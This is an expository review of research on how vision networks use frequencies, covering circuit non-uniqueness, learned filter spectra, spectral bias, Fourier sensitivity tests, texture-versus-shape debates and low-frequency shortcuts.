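Without a theory, finding the part of a network that performs a task means searching through subsets of its units, and a single layer of 256 units has $2^{256}$ subsets, about $10^{77}$. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Adolfi and colleagues for the claim that listing all the circuits in a complex model is computationally intractable. Practical methods therefore score components one at a time, which can miss components that compensate for each other, like the frequencies in the network that adds on a circle.

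A huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. A list of 60 names has more than $10^{81}$ possible orders, and a computer sorts it instantly. Calling a search problem intractable in the worst case usually means that no efficient procedure is expected to solve every instance. Trained networks may be much easier than the hardest instances. Simon and colleagues similarly argue that deep learning theory in general should prefer accurate predictions about average cases to rigorous bounds on the worst case. Gradient training offers a precedent, since it fails to learn parity but can learn hierarchical tasks with local clues.

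I find this reply reasonable but incomplete. It needs evidence that circuits in trained networks are typically easy to find, and the published successes are a selected sample. An approximate search may also be good enough for many purposes, but someone would have to show how much it misses.

Even with unlimited computing power, a network's behaviour might not have a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the possible circuits and test each against the field's standards. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations.

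They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for each inside the network. In a causal test, they set one of the algorithm's internal variables to the value it would have on another input, made the matching change in the network, and checked that the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several locations.

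XOR is a simple example of how such explanations can conflict. One algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" and "both are 1", then checks that the first holds and the second doesn't. Another computes "only the left input is 1" and "only the right is 1", then checks whether either holds. They always give the same answer, but only the second keeps track of which input was 1. The standard tests may not determine which algorithm the network uses, even though that seems like a factual question.

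XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few tests that could rule out a candidate circuit. Photographs provide far more tests, but a network that classifies them also contains far more candidate circuits, so we can't tell from XOR whether the ambiguity grows or shrinks with network size.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that passes the relevant tests. For those who think understanding requires a single explanation, they discuss stricter criteria and the option of requiring several complementary kinds of test. The pragmatic position seems right to me for prediction on inputs like those already tested. It is less satisfactory for an auditor who wants to know whether a network keeps track of a particular fact, because two explanations that predict the same outputs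 can disagree about whether it does.

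## The frequencies in learned filters and the order in which frequencies are learned

A Fourier transform of a filter's weights shows which frequencies the filter passes, so people can't disagree about this as they can about what a unit means. Researchers have measured millions of learned filters, and they have also followed networks through training to see which frequencies of a function the networks fit first. Both kinds of study find strong regularities, but the first kind describes the filters and the second describes the function the network is learning.

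### Why first layers look alike

Many filters in a trained first layer resemble Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out under a bell-shaped envelope. In one dimension,

$$g(x) = e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\cos(\omega_0 x).$$

The filter's multiplier peaks at $\omega_0$ and falls off over a range of about $1/\sigma$ on either side, so a filter with a wider envelope responds to a narrower range of frequencies. In an image the wave also has a direction, so the filter responds to stripes and edges at one orientation.

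The obvious explanation is that networks need such filters to recognise objects. Very low frequencies mostly reflect lighting and very high ones are often noise, so a preference for the middle would make sense. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, argue against this. They split small image patches into principal components, the directions along which patches vary most. For natural images, each component is close to a single frequency. The energy of $K$ filters $w_k$ at component $u_i$ is then

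$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot u_i)^2.$$

This profile is roughly flat before training and peaks at intermediate frequencies afterward. The profiles of VGG11 networks (a standard classifier) trained from different random starts had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with each other, and 0.80 to 0.92 with the profile of a ResNet.

Yet the networks could do well without this profile. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights, deeper VGG networks did about as well on CIFAR-10 as with a trained first layer. They also trained networks on random labels, which don't correspond to the objects in the images, and the resulting profiles correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels.

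Their own explanation comes from a linear network with one hidden layer. If labels are uncorrelated with the individual components, and so are different patches of the same image, the energy after $t$ training steps of size $\eta$ is approximately

$$e_i \propto \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i^2$ is the average squared size of component $i$ in the training patches. Natural images vary far more at low frequencies, so $\lambda_i$ falls as frequency rises. Suppose it is 10, 1 and 0.1 for a low, a middle and a high frequency. With small steps, the formula gives these energies:

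| Training so far ($\eta t$) | Low frequency | Middle frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0095 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |

During training, the peak moves from low to higher frequencies, and stopping after a moderate time leaves it in the middle. Unlimited training would end in whitening, which scales each frequency by the inverse of its typical size and so removes the correlation between neighbouring positions. Real first layers remove only part of the correlation. Colour values ten pixels apart have a correlation above 0.5, while the outputs of a learned first layer at that distance have a correlation of about 0.2. Chowers and Weiss report that the formula also fits the profiles of nonlinear VGG and ResNet networks very well.

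This accounts for the band of frequencies but not for the stripes, because rotating a set of cleanly oriented filters into mixtures of one another can leave them with no clear orientation without changing the energy profile.

### A few spatial patterns in the deeper layers

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected 1.46 billion 3×3 filters from 647 public models covering 11 tasks and 71 data sets. A 3×3 filter has nine numbers, so nine principal components are enough to build any such filter. These components looked similar for most tasks and kinds of image. The clearest exceptions were discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones.

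Models differed more in how heavily they used each pattern. Gavrikov and Keuper measured this with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log_{10} a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the share of the variation among a layer's filters that pattern $i$ accounts for. If every filter is a scaled copy of one pattern, $H$ is 0, and if all nine patterns contribute equally, it is 0.95. On average it fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, which corresponds to about 5.6 and 3.2 equally used patterns. The fall was steepest in networks that were larger than their task required. Models from a leaderboard for adversarial robustness had more varied filters than ordinary ImageNet models, though a comparison of existing models can't isolate the cause.

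A 3×3 filter has only nine weights, which limits how much its pattern can vary, so similarity between such filters is less surprising. Guth and Ménard also trained a VGG network on ImageNet with 7×7 filters, which allow more variety. From the second layer on, the principal patterns were nearly the same in every layer, though they widened slightly with depth. The layers differed mainly in how strongly they used each pattern. Networks with 3×3 and 5×5 filters had recognisably the same patterns, as did networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training on random labels distorted the patterns only slightly.

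If the spatial patterns hardly depend on the task, whatever a network learns about its task must be mostly in how it mixes channels. To test this, Guth and Ménard fixed the spatial part and let training set only the channel mixing. Every channel passed through the five leading patterns and their negatives, then through ReLU. The negatives prevent ReLU from losing information, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) = a.$$

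These networks recovered most of the usual accuracy. Their channel weights did depend on the labels. After alignment, networks trained on true and on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the similarity of randomly rotated weights and 1 is roughly the highest similarity possible for a network of that size. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels were much more alike. The experiments used simplified VGG networks, so they provide less evidence about designs with other kinds of layer.

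### Eight filters for a whole network

Depthwise-separable networks have this division built in. An ordinary layer has a separate filter for every pair of input and output channels. A depthwise-separable layer applies one filter to each input channel and then mixes the results across channels at each position. With 96 channels in and out and 7×7 filters, this reduces the number of weights from 451,584 to 13,920. The spatial filters are also easy to study, because nothing else in the layer combines neighbouring positions.

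In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) claim that depthwise separable convolutional networks converge to eight filters. They gathered 7×7 filters from trained models and used an autoencoder to compress each one to a single number. Decoding 50 evenly spaced values of that number gave 50 candidate filters. They then replaced every filter $f$ in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional classifier, with the closest match of the form $af' + b$, where $f'$ is a candidate. Next they removed candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed high until only about ten remained. A second search near those ten produced the final eight.

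The eight filters can be tested in two ways: by swapping them into a trained network with no further training, or by training a new network with the filters frozen from the start. Babaiee and colleagues did both, on ImageNet:

| Model | Spatial filters | Ordinary training | Trained with eight frozen filters | Eight filters swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 79.7% | 80.2% | 80.3% → 73.1% |
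| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 82.5% | 82.7% | 83.0% → 76.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 18,048 | 84.3% | 84.6% | 84.9% → 79.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 85.8% → 81.2% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.3% → 76.0% |

The ConvNeXt networks in the last column had extra pretraining, so they start slightly higher. HorNet has a substantially different design, and none of its filters guided the search.

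The frozen-filter results don't show that these eight filters are special. Guth and Ménard cite work by Cazenavette and colleagues in which spatial filters frozen at random values performed about as well as learned ones, once training had adjusted the channel mixing. Chowers and Weiss's results with frozen first layers are consistent with this. When Babaiee and colleagues tried eight random filters, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, but they swapped the filters into trained networks, where most drastic changes would ruin accuracy. A fairer comparison would be to train a network from the start with its filters fixed to eight random ones.

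The swap is better evidence about what networks converge to. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny had 76.7% accuracy with eight well-chosen filters but only 1.0% with ten filters taken at even intervals from the same autoencoder, so its learned filters are close to the chosen eight. The swap still lowered accuracy by six points, which means that the trained network was using some of the differences between its own filters and those eight.

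The eight filters perform operations familiar from classical image processing. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, modelled them with a discrete version of the Gaussian, the bell curve used for blurring, and differences between its neighbouring values. One filter blurs, one sharpens, two measure the slope of a blurred image across and down, and four take slopes at a very fine scale, about half a grid step off centre. Networks built from these idealised filters were almost as accurate on ImageNet as networks with learned ones, and letting training adjust the widths of the Gaussians added very little accuracy. The best way to choose the widths was to match how far each learned filter spreads, while minimising the weight-by-weight difference from the learned filter gave less accurate networks.

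The models make it possible to say which frequencies the filters pass. In one dimension, with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$, blurring and taking the slope have multipliers of size

$$e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \omega\, e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}.$$

Blurring keeps low frequencies. The slope filter removes flat regions and very fine detail, and responds most strongly at $\omega = 1/\sigma$, which is a wave about 6.3 steps long if $\sigma$ is one step. Taking the difference between two neighbouring values multiplies a wave's amplitude by $2\sin(\omega/2)$, which is greatest when the values alternate at every step of the grid. Together, these filters cover the whole range of frequencies.

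These frequencies are measured on the layer's own grid. ConvNeXt first downsamples the image by a factor of four, so 6.3 steps in its first stage span about 25 image pixels, and the steps get larger in later stages. The filter also slides over a map of activations instead of an image, and slow variation in that map need not come from slow variation in brightness.

### What ReLU does to a frequency

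The reason is the nonlinearity between layers. When a wave passes through ReLU, the result is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta - \frac{2}{15\pi}\cos 4\theta + \cdots$$

The sizes are 0.32 for the constant, 0.5 for the original wave, 0.21 for the wave at twice the original frequency and 0.04 for the wave at four times the original frequency.

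If an image contains stripes that repeat every eight pixels and a first-layer filter passes them, the activations after ReLU also vary with periods of four and two pixels, which were not in the image. A second-layer filter tuned to a period of four pixels will respond to them. A second-layer filter that only blurs will also respond, because ReLU makes the average activation positive. This average is $1/\pi$ times the amplitude of the first filter's response, so it grows with the contrast of the stripes. The high-low frequency detectors in Inception V1 depend on the same effect.

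As a result, a filter in layer ten that passes only low frequencies may be reporting fine texture.

### Fitting low function frequencies first

Researchers have also studied how a network's output comes to fit its targets, rather than the filters it learns. If the target is $\sin x + \sin 2x$, the output typically resembles $\sin x$ first and fits the $\sin 2x$ component later. This tendency to fit low function frequencies before high ones is called spectral bias, or the frequency principle.

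Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high ones had up to ten times the amplitude. When they perturbed the trained weights in random directions, the high frequencies in the output also deteriorated well before the low ones.

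Researchers could not compute a full Fourier transform over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, so they added waves of noise to the target values. Low-frequency noise hurt performance on clean validation data. High-frequency noise did little harm at first, because the network fitted the true labels early and the noise only later. Stopping training before the network fitted the noise would have avoided most of the damage.

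Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, measured the order of learning more directly on real images. For each training image, they averaged the labels of all the images, giving the most weight to the images closest to it. This smoothed label is the low-frequency part of the target, and the remainder is the high-frequency part. They split the network's output in the same way and compared it with the target throughout training. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with several networks including the 16-layer VGG16, the error fell much faster in the low-frequency part than in the high-frequency part. The training method doesn't seem to matter much either. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes that researchers have observed the same order with quasi-Newton methods, which use more information about the loss than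 plain gradient descent does.

### Why the errors shrink at different rates

An approximation in which the network responds almost linearly to its weights explains the order. Let $f(x_i)$ be the output for training example $i$, $y_i$ the target and $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ the error. Gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$ changes the weights $\theta$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\sum_j r_j\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

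The outputs change as the weights do, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -\eta\sum_j K_{ij}\,r_j, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

The number $K_{ij}$ records how much learning from example $j$ changes the answer to example $i$. In a very wide network each weight barely moves, so $K$ stays nearly constant. The errors can then be written as a sum of eigenvectors of $K$, patterns that $K$ only scales. The part $c_k$ of the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ shrinks independently of the rest:

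$$c_k(t) = c_k(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}.$$

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this for actual training.

The derivation so far shows only that patterns with large eigenvalues are learned first. Low frequencies are learned first because slowly varying patterns have larger eigenvalues, which Cao and colleagues showed for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that, in shallow networks, the time needed to learn frequency $k$ grows as $k^2$.

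As an example, let the eigenvalues be $100/k^2$, so that they run from 100 to 1, and let $\eta$ be 0.001:

| Frequency $k$ | Eigenvalue | Error left after 184 steps | Steps until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | below 0.001% | 46 |
| 2 | 25 | 1% | 184 |
| 5 | 4 | 48% | 1,151 |
| 10 | 1 | 83% | 4,605 |

If training stops after 184 steps, the learned function contains almost all of the two slowest waves, about half of the third and a sixth of the fastest.

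Networks of ordinary width change $K$ as they learn, so the exponential predicts the order in which frequencies are learned well but the exact times poorly. Rahaman and colleagues found that the shape of the data also matters, and that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated surface within the input space. On a tightly wound curve, for instance, a function that changes slowly across the space can change quickly along the curve.

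Spectral bias is one proposed explanation of why large networks generalise, since a network that can fit its data with a slowly varying function will learn that function before a rapidly varying one. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, still call this a hypothesis. Spectral bias would also help explain why parity is hard to learn. Flipping any single bit of a string changes its parity, so parity has about the highest function frequency possible. In physics, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, used networks to reconstruct physical functions to within a few percent from constraints that infinitely many functions satisfy. They attribute this to the bias of training towards smooth solutions.

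Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, confirmed spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also found that changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the function's frequencies overall while lowering them near the examples of each class. A good classifier's output has to stay stable around the examples of each class and still change between classes.

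### Why this says nothing yet about image frequency

Spectral bias doesn't imply that networks learn the broad shapes in photographs first and rely on them most. Xu and colleagues state that their "frequency" is not image frequency.

Shuffling pixels can change the frequencies in the images without changing the frequencies in the labels. Suppose someone rearranges the pixels of every handwritten digit in the same random way. The distances between images stay the same, so Xu and colleagues' split of the labels into low and high frequencies doesn't change. A fully connected network, like the one they used for digits, doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn those frequencies in the same order as before. But the frequencies in the images are now very different, because the smooth strokes have become scattered dots.

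Networks do tend to learn low image frequencies first, but for a different reason. For a linear model, $f(x) = w\cdot x$, the matrix above becomes $K_{ij} = x_i\cdot x_j$. Its eigenvalues are proportional to the $\lambda_i^2$ in Chowers and Weiss's formula, the average squared size of each image component. The model learns low image frequencies first because photographs vary most at those frequencies, and it would learn fine detail first if photographs varied most in fine detail. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues likewise found that the spectral bias of real classifiers is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images.

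### How often a recurrent network changes its answer

In *Empirical Analysis of the Inductive Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ishii, Ueda and Miyao (2023) studied another kind of frequency, how often a recurrent network's output changes as it reads a sequence. They generated 500 random sequences of 100 symbols and labeled each position 0 or 1, with at most five label changes per sequence. They trained the networks on only the labels just before and after each change, at most ten per sequence, and then had them label every position.

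The simplest solution is to keep each label until the next change, but all of the designs usually failed to find it. On most sequences, the loss on the unseen positions was higher than for random guessing, and the outputs oscillated between the known labels. LSTMs and GRUs oscillated slowly, while plain recurrent networks tended to oscillate fast. Extra layers made the LSTMs oscillate even more slowly, and larger hidden states made them oscillate slightly faster.

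LSTMs and GRUs have a low-frequency bias relative to plain networks, but they still change their answers more often than the labels require. Gates are an obvious possible cause of the bias, since plain networks lack them, but a comparison of whole designs can't confirm this. The result also describes networks after training, so it doesn't show the order in which they learned different frequencies.

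### Weight decay and the energy in filters

Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, tries to connect spectral bias with the weights of a real classifier by studying weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight towards zero during training. In the first layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, high-frequency energy grew to 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay and to 2.4 times with it. Lu describes this as a 3.2-fold suppression, which correctly compares the increases in energy (4.5 and 1.4 times the starting value). The final energy was 2.3 times lower with weight decay than without it.

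Lu calls weight decay a low-pass filter, but this measurement doesn't establish that. Weight decay shrinks all weights, and the ratio covers only the high-frequency band, so shrinking every filter uniformly would give the same result. Lu has better evidence of selectivity from a small network fitted to three sine waves. Moderate weight decay reduced that network's fit to the slowest wave by 3% and to the faster two by 43% and 34%. But this experiment concerns the frequencies of the function the network learns, whereas the energy in a filter concerns image frequencies.

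The energy in a filter also doesn't determine which frequencies decide the label. A later layer can multiply a weak channel by ten or ignore a strong one, as Chowers and Weiss's networks must have done to compensate for random first layers. The order of learning doesn't determine it either, since the last pattern a network fits may be the one that separates two similar classes. Lu's network with weight decay had less high-frequency energy in its filters than the one without. As this would suggest, it did over 6% better on images that had lost their fine detail. But it did worse on images with added random noise, where the filters alone would probably have led us to expect it to do better too.

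## Filtering and altering test images to find what a network relies on

Researchers can find out which frequencies decide the label by removing one band of them from the images and measuring how far accuracy falls. They can do the same with a visual cue such as colour. If a classifier gets 90% of ordinary photographs right and 45% of blurred ones, its relative accuracy is 50%, which suggests that it relied on the fine detail that blurring removes.

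*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) lists several versions of this design. Some studies add noise at one frequency, some filter frequencies out, and one measures how far an image must move along a given frequency before the predicted label changes. These tests can disagree, because a network that doesn't use a frequency in ordinary images may still fail when someone adds strong noise at that frequency. Altering only the test images shows how an existing network performs without a cue, while retraining the network on altered images shows whether the remaining cues are enough to learn the task.

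### Detail that people barely see

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) suspected that networks learn statistical regularities that training and test images happen to share, rather than what objects look like. They made two altered copies each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The first copy kept only the lower frequencies, about 37% of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image and 6% of those in an SVHN image. The second deleted a random tenth of the frequencies, the same ones in every image. Judging by the sample images, people could still recognise the objects easily.

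Jo and Bengio trained networks on one version and tested them on all three. The gap between a network's best and worst test accuracy reached 28%. In some cases, networks trained on ordinary images did at least 18% worse on the low-frequency version. Increasing the depth from 92 layers to 200 hardly helped. Training on all three versions together closed the gap.

The gap shows that a network used something the filter removed, but it may have used outlines as well. Before the test, it had never seen an image without fine detail, so it had no reason to learn to do without that detail. Their conclusion that the networks were not learning high-level concepts therefore goes further than the evidence.

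Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part. They show eight test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly. It also classified the high-frequency part of each correctly, though people can barely make out what that part shows, and misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. Relying on high-frequency detail makes the network fragile, because removing that detail barely alters how the image looks but changes the network's prediction.

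The eight images were selected examples. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only one part of each image, then tested them on whole images:

| Cutoff between low and high | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on low frequencies | 62% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Trained on high frequencies | 20% | 9% | 10% | 13% |

All the networks reached at least 94% accuracy on their training images, but what they learned from high frequencies was almost useless on ordinary images, where guessing would score 10%.

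*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports a result that seems to conflict with this one, but the two studies used different kinds of test images. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs with all but the high frequencies removed. It scored over 50% on images filtered in the same way, even though they looked almost blank until the researchers rescaled them. Wang and colleagues tested on whole images, which contain strong low frequencies that their high-frequency networks had never seen. Together, the results suggest that fine detail carries a lot of information about the class, but that a network trained on detail alone can't necessarily use it in a normal photograph.

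### Adding one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues also measured sensitivity to each frequency separately. They added a single wave to a test image $X$:

$$\tilde X = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of one frequency and direction with an L2 norm of 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. They tested each wave on many images and plotted the error rates in a Fourier heat map, which has low frequencies in the centre. On CIFAR-10 they used $v = 4$. In one colour channel of a 32×32 image, that wave raises and lowers brightness by up to about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is plainly visible.

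An ordinarily trained network made many errors at all frequencies except the lowest. Training on images with random Gaussian noise greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. Adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the loss, had the same effect. Wang and colleagues also found that adversarial training made a network largely insensitive to the highest frequencies.

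The maps help explain how networks perform on more realistic corruptions. Noise and many kinds of blur mostly affect high frequencies, whereas fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones. Yin and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 15 such corruptions. One used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
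|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast change | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both improved accuracy on images corrupted by noise and blur but reduced it on images with fog or altered contrast. AutoAugment avoided most of this trade-off, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair.

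Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same spectrum as fog, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the heaviest. The network did become less sensitive to single low-frequency waves, so frequency alone does not explain how it responds to fog. Their explanation is that natural images carry most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones. Another likely reason is that an average spectrum records the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up. They drew each wave in the noise independently, while the waves in fog form a coherent pattern. A heat map therefore predicts the response to single waves better than the response to the combinations that real weather produces.

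### How wide a band people and networks use

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) uses critical-band masking, a method from hearing research, to compare networks with people. Researchers add noise to an image in one band of frequencies and increase it until recognition fails. If a little noise is enough, the network or person depends heavily on that band.

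Fourteen people and 76 pretrained networks sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories. The photographs were grey and had only 20% of their normal contrast, which left room for the noise. Each of seven noise bands spanned one octave, or a doubling of frequency. For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength at which accuracy dropped to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the seven results. With $\sigma$ as the curve's standard deviation in octaves, its width at half its height is

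$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4} \approx 2.35\,\sigma.$$

For people, $\sigma$ was 0.42, which gives a band one octave wide, centred on about 40 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found similarly narrow bands for letters and striped patterns. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise at frequencies too high or too low to affect people still disrupted the networks.

The human bandwidth estimate is less precise than it looks because it depends mainly on two measurements. The fitted curve peaks midway between two of the tested bands and is close to zero at the other five. Fitting each person separately gave an average of 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54. That average is still well below the bandwidth of the narrowest network, which supports the claim that networks use a wider band than people do.

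Ten of the networks were ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training. The band was wider in those with stronger training, so the training was probably the cause. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' heat maps if the extra width is mostly at low frequencies, where they also found adversarially trained networks to be weaker.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust to attack. Among ordinary networks, those with narrower bands tended to resist attacks better. Among adversarially trained networks, the trend was reversed, and it disappeared when the researchers used a weaker, more common attack. They think this attack was too weak to separate the networks, since even light adversarial training protected against it. These results are poor evidence that narrowing the band would help, because the correlation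 changes direction between groups of networks and the researchers didn't test the idea by narrowing a network's band.

### Texture or local shape

Besides filtering images by frequency, researchers can alter shape and texture separately. In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by surface patterns, while people use shape. They tested both on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A viewer's shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape. Subramanian and colleagues put it at 0.99 for people and between 0.1 and 0.2 for most of their 76 networks. Networks with narrower frequency bands had more shape bias, although bandwidth explained only 29% of the variation.

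Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, which doesn't establish which one it needs when they agree. They also point out that the supposed texture in the test images included colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, so the network received more evidence for the texture class. The people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

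Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6×6 grid also breaks up parts of the object (local shape). To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while largely preserving edges. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table shows accuracy relative to accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

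| Viewer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture filter | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with much of the texture removed, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mostly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance.

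The 6×6 shuffle removed more shape than the texture filter removed texture, though. By the researchers' measurements, the filter left 49% of the high-frequency energy and 55% of the local variation in brightness, while the shuffle left only 18% on their score for shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore probably have lost more accuracy to the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues repeated the comparison with a blur that left only 31% of the high-frequency energy and report broadly similar patterns, but a stronger blur also removes more shape.

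Another concern is that most of the images were the validation photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently in each category. Such images may contain several sufficient cues, so the network can still label them correctly after one is removed. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, relative accuracy was 24% under the local shuffle and 62% under the texture filter, compared with 80% under the texture filter on the 16-category test. Part of that last difference may arise because 1,000 classes are harder to tell apart. The ranking held, with 88% of classes depending more on local shape than on texture.

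The comparison with people depends on the scoring rule. A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, whereas people just picked a category. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the network's top choice instead, the local-shuffle score rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXt V2, which nearly closed the gap between ConvNeXt V2 and people.

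The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues think the networks may have relied on local shape in the cue-conflict images, because the textures in them contained pieces of outline. Both experiments are consistent with older convolutional networks depending more on small regions of an image than on the overall outline. The evidence against a bias specifically towards texture is reasonably good for ImageNet but doesn't extend to every kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite photographs, the texture filter hurt performance much more, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

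### Low-frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network uses to predict the class even though better evidence is available. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, point out that earlier frequency studies mostly used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose objects have recognisable shapes. They instead studied tasks in which fine patterns matter most, including classifying fabrics, types of ground and tissue samples under a microscope.

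In one experiment, researchers divided each image into components from the lowest frequency to the highest. They then removed components from the test images, without retraining the network, and measured how much its accuracy fell after each removal. A few of the lowest-frequency components accounted for most of the accuracy. On its own, this is weak evidence that the network relies on a shortcut, because those components also carry most of an image's energy, so removing them changes the image most.

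Şirin and colleagues got better evidence by removing the lowest components from both training and test images and training new networks from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary test data rose by up to 10%. Removing part of an image can't add information about its class, so the original networks must have been using the available information poorly. Şirin and colleagues think the low components mostly carried shading and camera effects, which are easy to learn but less informative than fine patterns. On CIFAR-10, the same treatment improved accuracy by only 0.6%.

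The shortcut also affected robustness. Fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of some ordinarily trained networks by as much as 70%, and retraining without the lowest-frequency components recovered up to 40%. Slight blurring hardly affected the original networks, because they made little use of fine detail. A network can therefore rely too much or too little on fine detail, depending on the task. Jo and Bengio's worry about invisible detail doesn't apply to fabrics, because the network should be using fine detail there.

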